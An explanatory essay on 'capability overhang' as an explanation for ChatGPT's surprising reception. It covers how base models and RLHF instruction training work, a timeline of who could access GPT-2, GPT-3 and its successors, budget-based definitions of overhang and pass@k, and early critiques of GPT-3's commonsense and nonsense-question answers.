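# Capability overhang and the surprise of ChatGPT: why earlier AI systems were underestimated

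## Language models and chatbots before and at the launch of ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that converses in writing. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, opened it to the public on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days. It surprised the public and many experts, and its reception surprised OpenAI's executives. Yet OpenAI had been selling access to closely related systems for months, and to their predecessors for more than two years. One explanation is a *capability overhang*, meaning that the abilities that impressed people in December 2022 already existed, but people had not found them, could not access them or were not using them. How much of the surprise this explains depends on what the earlier systems were, who could use them and how they responded to questions.

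### How a language model continues text

Underneath ChatGPT is a language model: a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters) that its makers train to predict the next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI, on its *Pricing* page (2022), counted 1,000 tokens as about 750 words. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, training adjusts the parameters so as to make

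$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible over an enormous collection of web pages and books. The sum shrinks whenever the network gives a high probability to the token that really did come next.

The same network can then write by continuing a text that someone supplies, called a prompt. The software computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Nothing in this procedure marks the prompt as a question to be answered. Until a network like this is trained to follow instructions, researchers call it a base model. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters.

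OpenAI gave a good example of the trouble this causes in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). GPT-3 was prompted to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the output OpenAI published, it instead listed four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), explained the behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." A line like that on a web page may well belong to a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise, so GPT-3's output was a reasonable prediction even though it was useless as a reply.

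The list also shows very little about what GPT-3 had learned about Apollo 11, since a model could produce it whether it had plenty of information on the subject or none. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to change the prompt. They might put a similar request about volcanoes first, write a good short answer beneath it, add the Moon request, and end with the word "Answer:". The most likely continuation is then an explanation of the Moon landing, if the model has learned enough to produce one. OpenAI expected people to use GPT-3 this way. When OpenAI (2020) began offering the model, it told customers that the system would try to match the pattern in their prompt, and that they could "program" it by showing it a few examples.

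### Training a model to follow requests

The alternative is to change the model so that plain requests work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3, producing a family of models called InstructGPT. Customers seldom sent instruction-like prompts to the regular GPT-3, presumably because they had learned that plain requests did not work well, so the team first had to ask its contractors to write some.

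The team used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. For the Moon request, a contractor would write a few sentences suitable for a child, and training would make GPT-3 more likely to continue that prompt with those sentences.

Next the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, for some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. For each pair in which people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training reduces

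$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer has the clearly higher score.

The last stage needed no new human labels. The language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. "Instruction training" covers the whole sequence, including versions that stop before the reinforcement learning.

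InstructGPT began its answer to a question about the Moon landing with "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Contractors strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but that preference does not settle the dispute over whether the training revealed an existing ability or added a new one.

Researchers had mostly compared language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Benchmarks allow two models to be compared on equal terms, and they work best where an answer is plainly right or wrong. The Moon request has no single right answer, and neither did most of what customers wanted. When Ouyang and colleagues had prompts from OpenAI's customers sorted by type, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 11.2% for brainstorming, while classification and question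 answering together made up under a fifth. These customers were experimenting with an early instruction-trained model, so the sample may not represent all customers. Still, benchmark scores gave a poor view of the uses that later made ChatGPT popular. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, drew a similar lesson for businesses at the time.

### Who could use what, and when

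OpenAI released its previous model, GPT-2, in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. It released the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the code and parameters of the full model in November (on the 5th, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019)). Anyone could download these files, though running them took some skill. An outsider, Adam King, built a website where anyone could type a sentence and watch GPT-2 continue it.

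OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and sold access through an API, which let a customer's program send in text and get text back. In January 2022 the API was still the company's only commercial product, as Kahn noted. Most people who came across GPT-3 did so inside another firm's app, perhaps without knowing it. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that, as of March 2021, more than 300 apps used GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and it produced 4.5 billion words a day.

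Customers did not have to write code, because the API came with the Playground, a web page where they could type prompts. OpenAI said that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software. After OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, people in supported countries could sign up and ask about the Moon landing in the Playground. From 27 January 2022, when InstructGPT became the default, they could expect a proper answer.

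By the autumn of 2022 the price had also fallen so far that it can hardly have been what kept ordinary people away. In 2020 The Next Web reported that OpenAI planned to charge $100 a month for 2 million tokens, and judged that most hobbyists could not afford it. By 2022 customers paid only for what they used. On 1 September the rate for Davinci, the largest model, dropped from $0.06 to $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, according to *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (Angela, 2022), a post on the company's forum. At that rate, the Moon request and a short answer, perhaps 60 tokens in all, cost about a tenth of a cent. New customers also got $18 of free credit, enough for about 675,000 words, which is about three quarters of the length of Shakespeare's complete works.

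| Date | System | Maker | Who could use it | Interface | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2, in four sizes | OpenAI | Anyone able to run it; from May, anyone with a browser | Download; an outsider's website | Free |
| 11 June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Approved applicants | API and Playground | Free at first; monthly plans from October 2020 |
| May 2021 (announced) | LaMDA | Google | Google staff; from August 2022, a limited group of outside testers | Internal tools, later a test app | Free |
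| 18 November 2021 | GPT-3 without a waiting list | OpenAI | Developers in supported countries | API and Playground | $0.06 per 1,000 tokens for the largest model |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT as the default model | OpenAI | The same developers | API and Playground | By the token |
| March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | The same developers | API and Playground | $0.06 per 1,000 tokens; $0.02 from September |
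| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | People in the United States | Public chat website | Free |
| November 2022 | Galactica | Meta | Anyone, until Meta withdrew the demonstration within days | Public website; download | Free |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | Developers in supported countries | API and Playground | $0.02 per 1,000 tokens |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Anyone who signed up, in supported countries | Public chat website | Free |

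Meta had put a free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on an open website in August, before ChatGPT launched. Other companies also had advanced chatbots. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentions Google's LaMDA, then available only in a test environment, and Sparrow, which the London laboratory DeepMind had described but decided not to release. The table lists no strong instruction-trained model on a free chat page open to anyone before 30 November.

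Outside developers might have built such a page on the API, but OpenAI's rules made that difficult, at least early on. Apps needed the company's approval before launch, and OpenAI warned in 2020 that open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts, were especially susceptible to misuse. A general chatbot fits that description. OpenAI later streamlined the approval process, so it was less of an obstacle by 2022.

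OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Customers had been able to use one member of that series, text-davinci-002, since March. According to VentureBeat, which drew on a post by the data company Scale, text-davinci-002 was trained on human-written answers and highly rated samples of model output, without reinforcement learning. The model with full RLHF, text-davinci-003, came out on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reports that it wrote more clearly and handled complex instructions better, and ActuIA reported that it cost the same as the other Davinci models. Before the launch, the public had access to a related model for about eight months, but to a very similar one for only two days. Arguments that "the same model" had long been available are therefore based on text-davinci-002.

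### The launch

OpenAI announced ChatGPT in modest terms, calling it "a sibling model to InstructGPT" and making it free during a "research preview" (OpenAI, 2022). Through the preview, OpenAI wanted to collect users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Users who sent feedback could enter a contest for up to $500 in API credits.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method as InstructGPT but used a new kind of data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the older InstructGPT examples, which it had rewritten as dialogues. ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions, so a user who got a poor first answer could complain and try again. OpenAI also compared the two models on a trick request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote as if the visit had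 happened and Columbus had enjoyed it. ChatGPT's answer noted that Columbus died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the modern country.

In a long and frank list of limitations, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, was wordy, and might claim not to know something but then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. The last flaw is a milder form of the Moon-landing problem, because even after training, what a user could get out of the model still depended partly on the wording.

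*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that people used ChatGPT in its first 24 hours to debug code, write a cookie recipe, draft a *Seinfeld* script and do a good deal of homework, among other things.

### How many people used it

A million people tried ChatGPT in its first five days, including any who never used it again. That was still at least ten times the "tens of thousands" of developers who, by OpenAI's count, were using its API a year earlier.

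The most widely repeated figure for ChatGPT's early use is 100 million users in January 2023. This is an outside estimate by analysts at the bank UBS of how many people used ChatGPT at least once that month. *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 6 November 2023 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million *weekly* users. Someone who uses ChatGPT once a month is included in the monthly total but in only about one of every four weekly totals, so the two figures do not show that growth had stalled. Altman's figure does not confirm the UBS estimate either, because it measures a different quantity at a much later date.

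The Pew Research Center found that 14% of adults in the United States had tried ChatGPT at least once by March 2023, which is about 36 million of some 260 million people. If UBS was right about January, then well over half of that month's users were abroad or under 18. That is quite possible for a free website that students took to quickly. The growth was extraordinary either way, but the survey cannot confirm UBS's estimate, so "tens of millions within two months" is the safer statement.

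### Whose surprise, and about what?

OpenAI's leaders were also surprised. "This was definitely surprising," Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told Kahn. Altman said that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything". Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted he had doubted that the release would work, and early testers had been lukewarm. The leaders knew the model, having listed its strengths and faults and sold related models to developers, but by their own account they misjudged how much attention it would get.

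They may have underestimated the technology as well. In March 2021 OpenAI had told developers that it thought there were "still many new capabilities of GPT‑3 yet to be discovered", and invited them to help find them.

People who had never used the Playground were more likely to be surprised by what ChatGPT could do, such as explain the Moon landing to a child and then repeat the explanation in rhyme. If text-davinci-002 could already do this in March, they had underestimated a system that was on sale at the time. Someone surprised only by how many people used ChatGPT could still have had an accurate view of the model. An expert who had expected such a chatbot ten years later may have been right about every existing system and wrong only about how soon the next one would come.

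## What "capability overhang" means

Someone who was amazed in December 2022 by an answer that text-davinci-002 could have given that March had encountered a capability overhang. By then people had been writing about "overhangs" in AI for more than a decade, mostly about computers, and the meaning has shifted again since. Writers have used the word for idle computers, unspent research money, undiscovered skills, closed systems and neglected products, and evidence that one of these exists often doesn't show that another does.

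### Idle computers and unspent money

The phrase *hardware overhang* is older than *capability overhang*. It was in use by May 2011, when the blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* relayed an argument based on Moore's law, the tendency of computing power to grow exponentially. The argument was that if computers keep improving while nobody solves the programming problem of human-level AI, the first such AI will probably run on a machine far faster than it needs. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea in a 2012 book chapter, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

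*Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the journal *Think*, described how people could then copy the AIs onto the cheap hardware until they outnumbered humans, and how each might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. To use invented numbers, if ten million suitable chips exist and one human-level AI needs a thousand of them, ten thousand AIs could be running soon after someone writes the program. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) contrasts this with the case where the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive. The first powerful AI would then be costly, and such systems would stay rare for a while.

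Some of Bostrom's readers doubted that so much hardware would be sitting unused. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of his book, one argued that if hardware is cheap and useful, a project close to human-level AI will already have bought plenty of it. Another replied that an AI might suddenly become able to use resources that were useless to it before, but admitted that this sudden jump would itself need explaining. A similar objection applies to language models. If GPT-3 had valuable hidden skills, it is odd that tens of thousands of developers, many of whom could have made money from those skills, failed to find them.

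"Hardware overhang" has no settled meaning, even among people who discuss it often. *Computing overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, applies the term to new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a 2023 post, reports that its author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, people could train such an AI on very little hardware. A claim that there is "enough" hardware is therefore meaningful only if it specifies how good the methods are.

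Andy Jones applied the idea to language models in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post from July 2020, weeks after GPT-3 appeared. Jones defined an overhang as a situation in which people had long been able to build a transformative AI but had not done so because nobody had realised it was possible. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so any of them could have put $1 billion into a model 100 times larger. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects of that size within months.

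The post also lists possible obstacles. The chips behind GPT-3 made up about 1% of the quarterly data-centre sales of Nvidia, the main supplier, so a single project 100 times larger could take a whole quarter's output. Nine months later Jones conceded that the prediction had fallen well short. The money was still available, but persuading the people who controlled it had been much harder than Jones had supposed.

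Jones's argument concerned a model that nobody had built, so discovering everything GPT-3 could do would not have changed the size of the overhang Jones described.

### Idle abilities

Two days before ChatGPT opened, Jack Clark wrote in issue 310 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that "today's models are far more capable than we think" and that the techniques for exploring them were "very juvenile". As evidence, he cited a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, which small models lack but larger ones have. People knew of these abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, so Clark asked how many others had gone unnoticed because nobody had tested for them.

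The list of 137 cases is weaker evidence of hidden abilities than it looks. An ability that appears only in a larger model is new to that model, and it is no longer hidden once a benchmark has detected it. The cases do support the more modest claim that people are bad at predicting which abilities a large model will have. We can guess from this that untested abilities exist, but the list doesn't show how many there are or whether anyone would want them.

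In December 2022 the technology press borrowed Clark's phrase to explain ChatGPT and blurred its meaning. The press still used "overhang" to mean skills that researchers had not begun to investigate, but it attributed ChatGPT's success to OpenAI giving everyone access to a largely familiar system. These are separate claims. If researchers already knew what the model could do and the public only lacked access, a free website was enough to end the overhang. If nobody knew, the website would have helped mainly by letting more people look for those skills.

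OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) gives the phrase another meaning, defining the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. For example, a user may know that a model can analyse a spreadsheet but never ask it to. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, treated the gap as a problem of product design in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, promising products that would bring everyday use closer to what the models could do.

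Three days after OpenAI published its definition, OpenAI's George Osborne (2026) gave a different one in *How countries can end the capability overhang*. He described the overhang as a gap between "those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else". If nobody used AI, there would be no overhang by his definition, but the overhang by OpenAI's would be as large as possible. Both definitions suit a company that sells AI tools, since they present low use as a problem that more use would solve. That does not make them wrong, but they are little help in judging whether anyone underestimated GPT-3.

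Economic value is also an awkward measure. A model might draft flawless contracts and still save a firm nothing if, for legal reasons unrelated to the model, a lawyer must check every line. To identify what people missed in 2022, it is better to compare the performance they got from models with the performance those models could have achieved.

### A definition with a budget

Take a model $M$, a task $T$ and a budget $B$, which may combine money, computing and people's time. Let $e$ be a way of using the model, such as a particular prompt, a set of tools or some light further training, and let $c(e)$ be its cost. If $S(M,T,e)$ is the model's average score on the task when someone uses it that way, the overhang is

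$$O(M,T,B)=\max_{e:\,c(e)\le B} S(M,T,e)\;-\;S_{\text{obs}}(M,T).$$

In words, it is the best performance that anyone could reach within the budget, minus the performance that people observe.

Whether a model has a capability overhang depends on how much effort is allowed for drawing out its abilities, just as the argument over hardware depends on the level of algorithms assumed. With unlimited effort, a company could retrain GPT-3 from scratch on whatever it liked, and every weakness would count as a hidden strength. With no effort, GPT-3 responds to the Moon-landing request with more requests. The claim that GPT-3 "could already" explain the Moon landing to a child may be true for a developer with an afternoon to spend and false for a schoolchild who types one sentence. Much of the disagreement about ChatGPT seems to come from people assuming different amounts of effort without saying so.

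Changing the resource budget can even reverse the ranking of two systems. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, distinguishes what a system could do with unlimited resources from what it does within a fixed budget. In its example, the task is to say whether two random bits differ. The old system receives only one of the bits, so it can do no better than chance. The new system receives both and could in principle always be right, but the only rule it can carry out within the budget is the opposite of the correct one, so it is always wrong. Any comparison of GPT-3 with ChatGPT therefore has to give both the same allowance of time and skill.

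Nobody can directly measure the best score a model could reach, because nobody can try every prompt. Finding a better prompt proves that an overhang existed, but a tester who finds nothing after a week hasn't ruled one out, since more time or a different tester might find one. A claim that a current model has a large overhang is therefore hard to refute.

The formula also leaves out what people believe. An overhang surprises only people who assumed they had already seen the best the model could do. A developer who has seen only mediocre output may still suspect that the model could do better, and someone who has seen ten hand-picked successes may overestimate what it can do.

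### Where the missing performance goes

The gap between reachable and observed performance has three parts, which the following example illustrates with invented figures. A base model is given a set of everyday requests for explanations, with a budget of one afternoon's work. Its score is the share of requests that get a good reply. Most members of the public can use the model only through other firms' apps, which wrap each request in a fixed prompt.

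| What the score describes | Score | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The best that any method within the budget could achieve | 80% | |
| The best that anyone has achieved so far | 70% | 10 points: elicitation gap |
| The best that most people could get through the apps open to them | 30% | 40 points: access gap |
| What people actually get | 10% | 20 points: use gap |

The overhang is 70 points. The *elicitation gap* is the part that exists because no one has yet found how to bring out the ability, and more or better testing would shrink it. A company could shrink the *access gap* by publishing its best prompt and opening its model to everyone, without discovering anything new. The *use gap* exists when people could get good results with what they have but do not, perhaps because they never think to ask. Clark was writing about elicitation and Simo about use, while the press account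 of ChatGPT was mostly about access.

The same arithmetic separates an overhang from new ability. Say ChatGPT's users got good replies to 85% of such requests, so the observed score rose by 75 points, from 10% to 85%. The older model could have supplied 70 of those points within the same budget, so they were overhang, and the other 5 were new. If the older model's ceiling had been 30%, only 20 points would have been overhang and 55 would have been new, but the public would have seen the same jump. Finding out how much of the performance was already there therefore requires testing the older model, not just recording how surprised people were.

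The table leaves out hardware overhang because it holds the model fixed. Spare chips may let a company build a better model, but they do not change what an existing model can do within a given budget. The remedies also differ, since clearing a capability overhang takes testing, wider access or better habits, none of which requires a larger model. Some people worried about AI's dangers used to argue that developers should advance as fast as possible so that idle hardware could never pile up and cause a sudden leap. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, rejects this as suicidal while nobody is close to solving alignment. That dispute has no bearing on whether developers should examine their existing models more closely.

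### Three awkward cases

If a user writes "Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon. Who was the first person to walk on the Moon?" and the model replies "Neil Armstrong", the model has shown that it can copy a name from the prompt, which is a real but modest ability. Because the prompt contained the answer, the reply isn't evidence of what the model knows about Apollo 11.

In Liu's theory, a system must treat two situations identically if they look identical to it, however long it computes. For example, a model asked whether the coin in your pocket lies heads up cannot exceed 50% accuracy over many fair tosses, no matter how much it reasons. If you tell it which way the coin lies, its accuracy rises to 100%, but only because you supplied the answer. Liu thus distinguishes reasoning and search, which use what a system already has, from a new fact in the prompt, which adds to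 it. Liu notes that a technique's name does not settle which is happening, since a search tool may sift material the system already had or fetch something new.

In practice, a tester can write one prompt before seeing the questions and use it for all of them. The volcano example placed above the Moon request would qualify, since it shows the model what an answer looks like and contains nothing about the Moon. Hints are harder to classify. If someone adds "check whether Columbus was alive in 2015" to OpenAI's trick request about his visit, the model still has to recall when he died, but the person has already spotted the trick. The score then reflects the work of both the person and the model, and a user who takes the request at face value would not get the same result.

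A model may fail at a task until someone trains it further on 1,000 examples. By the definition, this ability is part of the overhang only if the budget covers collecting the examples and running the training. That may be a small expense for a company with a data team, but a student with a free account could not afford it. InstructGPT needed many times more examples than this.

Even if a language model learns a task from only 1,000 examples, those examples might have taught it the task from nothing. To check, researchers can train a network of the same size, but with no earlier training, on the same examples. If that network learns almost nothing, most of what the task requires came from the language model's earlier training. The content of the examples also matters. A model that is trained on 1,000 short answers about animals and then explains the Moon landing well cannot have learned its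 facts about the Moon from those answers. It may have learned the habit of answering from them, and people disagree about whether such a habit is itself an ability.

The last case is a model that gets a problem right once in 100 tries. Researchers often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

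$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. It is under 10% with 10 attempts and about 95% with 300. The same model can therefore look hopeless on one attempt but rather good if it gets 100.

The 63% figure also assumes that every problem is equally hard. If the model instead always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the others, its average success on a single try is still 1%, but its success after 100 tries per problem is also only 1%. A single-try average of 1% is compatible with any pass@100 between 1% and 63%, so a tester has to run the repeated attempts to find it.

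Then someone has to pick out the right answer. This may be easy for a computer program, because all 100 versions can be run against a set of tests, but an essay or a medical question may take an expert. At the price of text-davinci-002 in the autumn of 2022, 100 attempts at the Moon request would have cost about 12 cents, but reading them at 20 seconds each would have taken more than half an hour. A person who can't tell good answers from bad and picks one at random again has only a 1% chance of getting the right one. Choosing the most common answer won't help if the right one appears once and the same mistake appears thirty times.

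A mediocre checker captures only part of the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept on average one correct answer and about five wrong ones. Someone who picks at random from the accepted answers will be right about 17% of the time, well below the 63% chance that at least one attempt is correct. The budget therefore has to cover choosing among the answers as well as generating them.

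Random guessing also does well on pass@k. On a question with four options, it has a 94% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries. A tester should check how often guessing would produce a rare success before calling it a hidden ability.

### The argument in five steps

People who attribute the surprise of 2022 to a capability overhang are usually making several claims at once. Here are those claims in order, each with the point where it might be wrong.

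1. The abilities that surprised people were already in earlier systems. This fails if the training that separated ChatGPT from those systems added the abilities, or if getting at them took more effort than an ordinary user would spend. It also depends on which earlier system one means. The claim is easiest to defend for text-davinci-003, which came out barely before ChatGPT. It would be far more interesting if it held for the GPT-3 of 2020, and there it is hardest to prove.

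2. People who could test these systems rated them too low. The best evidence would be judgements that testers put in writing before the launch, since people are apt to misremember what they expected. Some insiders may have rated the model correctly and misjudged only its audience, as OpenAI's executives said of themselves. And if developers with money at stake had searched the models thoroughly, there may have been little left for them to underrate.

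3. The form of release, more than new ability, changed the rating. The trouble is that several things changed together: the price, the sign-up, the chat window and the model itself. To separate them one needs cases where the model stayed the same and the interface changed, or the reverse. Meta's earlier free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, suggests that free public access was not sufficient on its own.

4. Forecasters and the public therefore misjudged the pace of progress. Here the weak word is "therefore". If people underrate every year's systems by the same amount, their idea of the *level* is too low but their idea of the *pace* is right, just as a clock that is always ten minutes slow still measures an hour correctly. Only an overhang that grows or shrinks distorts the pace. Forecasters could also have gone wrong for unrelated reasons, for example by expecting companies to spend less on larger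 models.

5. Present systems are probably underestimated too. This generalises from one episode, and conditions have changed a great deal since. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, and companies and outside testers search new models for abilities on purpose. Fame may also have led people to overrate the models. The three gaps need not move together either: testers may have closed most of the elicitation gap in some field while most people still use the tools for very little.

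Forecasters could have been too slow even without a capability overhang. If instruction training added most of what impressed people, forecasters may have missed how quickly models improved during 2022, rather than overlooked abilities that older models already had. In that case, anyone hoping to avoid the next surprise would do better to watch what companies are training than to re-examine the models already on sale.

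## Abilities that better prompting brought out

The first premise of the overhang argument is that earlier systems already had the abilities that surprised people in December 2022. A fairly clean way to test this is to change a model's prompt but not its parameters. If the answers improve, further training cannot be the reason. OpenAI's first customers could try this with GPT-3 from June 2020, and people who saw much the same outputs drew opposite conclusions.

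### Early verdicts on GPT-3

In August 2020, Gary Marcus, an entrepreneur and emeritus professor at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, published the best-known early assessment of GPT-3. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review, described the model as fluent but unreliable, with only a weak grasp of what its words meant. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

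Most of the prompts were openings of short stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell anything because you have a bad cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer has stained suit trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court. When asked where someone's clothes were after that person had left them at the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 wrote, "I have a lot of clothes."

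Marcus and Davis thought that GPT-3 had ended the juice story with the drinker's death because such an ending often follows sentences about someone who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which they put online, gives the complete results, and these fit the explanation rather well. When the teaspoon held bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant instead of grape juice, the drinker went to hospital in GPT-3's most probable continuation. Grape juice therefore had the worst outcome of the four, which suggests that the form of the story affected the ending more than the ingredient did.

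The same results also show that a single continuation is weak evidence of what GPT-3 could do. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt both at "temperature 0", where the software always picks the most probable next token, and at a setting where it picks with some randomness. In one story, a dining table was too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's continuation at temperature 0 had the door sawed in half, and the magazine printed this as an example of its confusion. At the other setting, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

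They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, and rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, then tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded every prompt the game handled well and didn't record how many there were. The failures are real, but they can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 would have failed on ordinary prompts.

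In June 2022, less than six months before ChatGPT, The Economist published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 questions with no sensible answer. When they asked, "When was the Golden Gate Bridge transported for the second time across Egypt?", GPT-3 answered October 2016. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it replied that they typically eat toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea. He thought most people missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in public text.

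In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) recalled email exchanges from that month in which he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Hofstadter, Marcus, Davis and the psychologist Steven Pinker were more impressed by its blunders.

### The same questions with a different prompt

Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to reword the questions, so they included a reworded example. They put a long introduction before the juice story, saying that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and ended the prompt with two options. GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture." They were unimpressed, since a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

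With only two options, a correct answer could also be a lucky guess, especially if someone tries several rewordings. A better test would keep the new introduction, replace the grape juice with bleach and see whether the answer changed to "dangerous".

People had worked on how GPT-3 handled nonsense questions long before Hofstadter's essay. In 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was only completing the conversation to fit the kind of AI the prompt suggested. He added two examples to the prompt and an introduction saying that a "brilliant AI" answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then answered the question about bonks with "yo be real".

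*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (Sabeti, 2020) tested this more thoroughly, with a longer prompt containing thirteen example questions. GPT-3 correctly classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of its mistakes on sensible questions concerned information it could not have had, such as the password to a stranger's email account.

These scores are good, but some of the errors seem to have come from the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a correct answer. The 29 includes this corrected answer. Sabeti also rewrote some of the nonsense examples as eight sensible questions, which are not in the totals. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because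 a nonsense example had mentioned Hawaii and rainbows. But it was doing more than matching words, since it correctly rejected a question about how many eyes a foot has and then answered that a chicken has two eyes and a spider has eight.

In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a LessWrong user called rictic responded to Hofstadter's essay by applying a similar prompt to his questions. Slides published by the National Academies show the same effect with a prompt that lets GPT-3 answer "Nonsense". GPT-3 gave that answer to the question about the Golden Gate Bridge and to Hofstadter's question about the world record for walking across the English Channel. The second answer is debatable because, as one of rictic's readers pointed out, an asylum seeker had walked through the Channel Tunnel in about eleven hours.

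Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and tested this ten days after the essay appeared. He added a third permitted answer, "I don't know", for questions that make sense but that the model cannot answer. GPT-3 still answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, although the question makes sense and has an answer (there are nine muses and eight planets). It answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It correctly rejected a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

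Some of the disagreement came from the settings. Under rictic's post, one reader reported that text-davinci-002 had dismissed sensible but obscure questions as nonsense. Another reader reran the questions, generating 20 answers to each and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This time the model replied to several that there was no record of the matter, but it failed a question about fitting ten elephants into a Tesla that it had previously got right.

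A third reader made a more serious objection, that the new prompt gives the game away. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so the model might start by giving a question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. Announcing that some questions will be nonsense might raise this to 1 in 3. Both numbers are guesses, but they show how much difference a warning can make. Suppose that the model must be 80% sure, or have odds of 4 to 1, before it objects. Starting from odds of 1 to 2, the question itself only has to multiply the odds by

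$$\frac{4/1}{1/2}=8.$$

Without the warning it has to multiply them by

$$\frac{4/1}{1/9{,}999}\approx 40{,}000.$$

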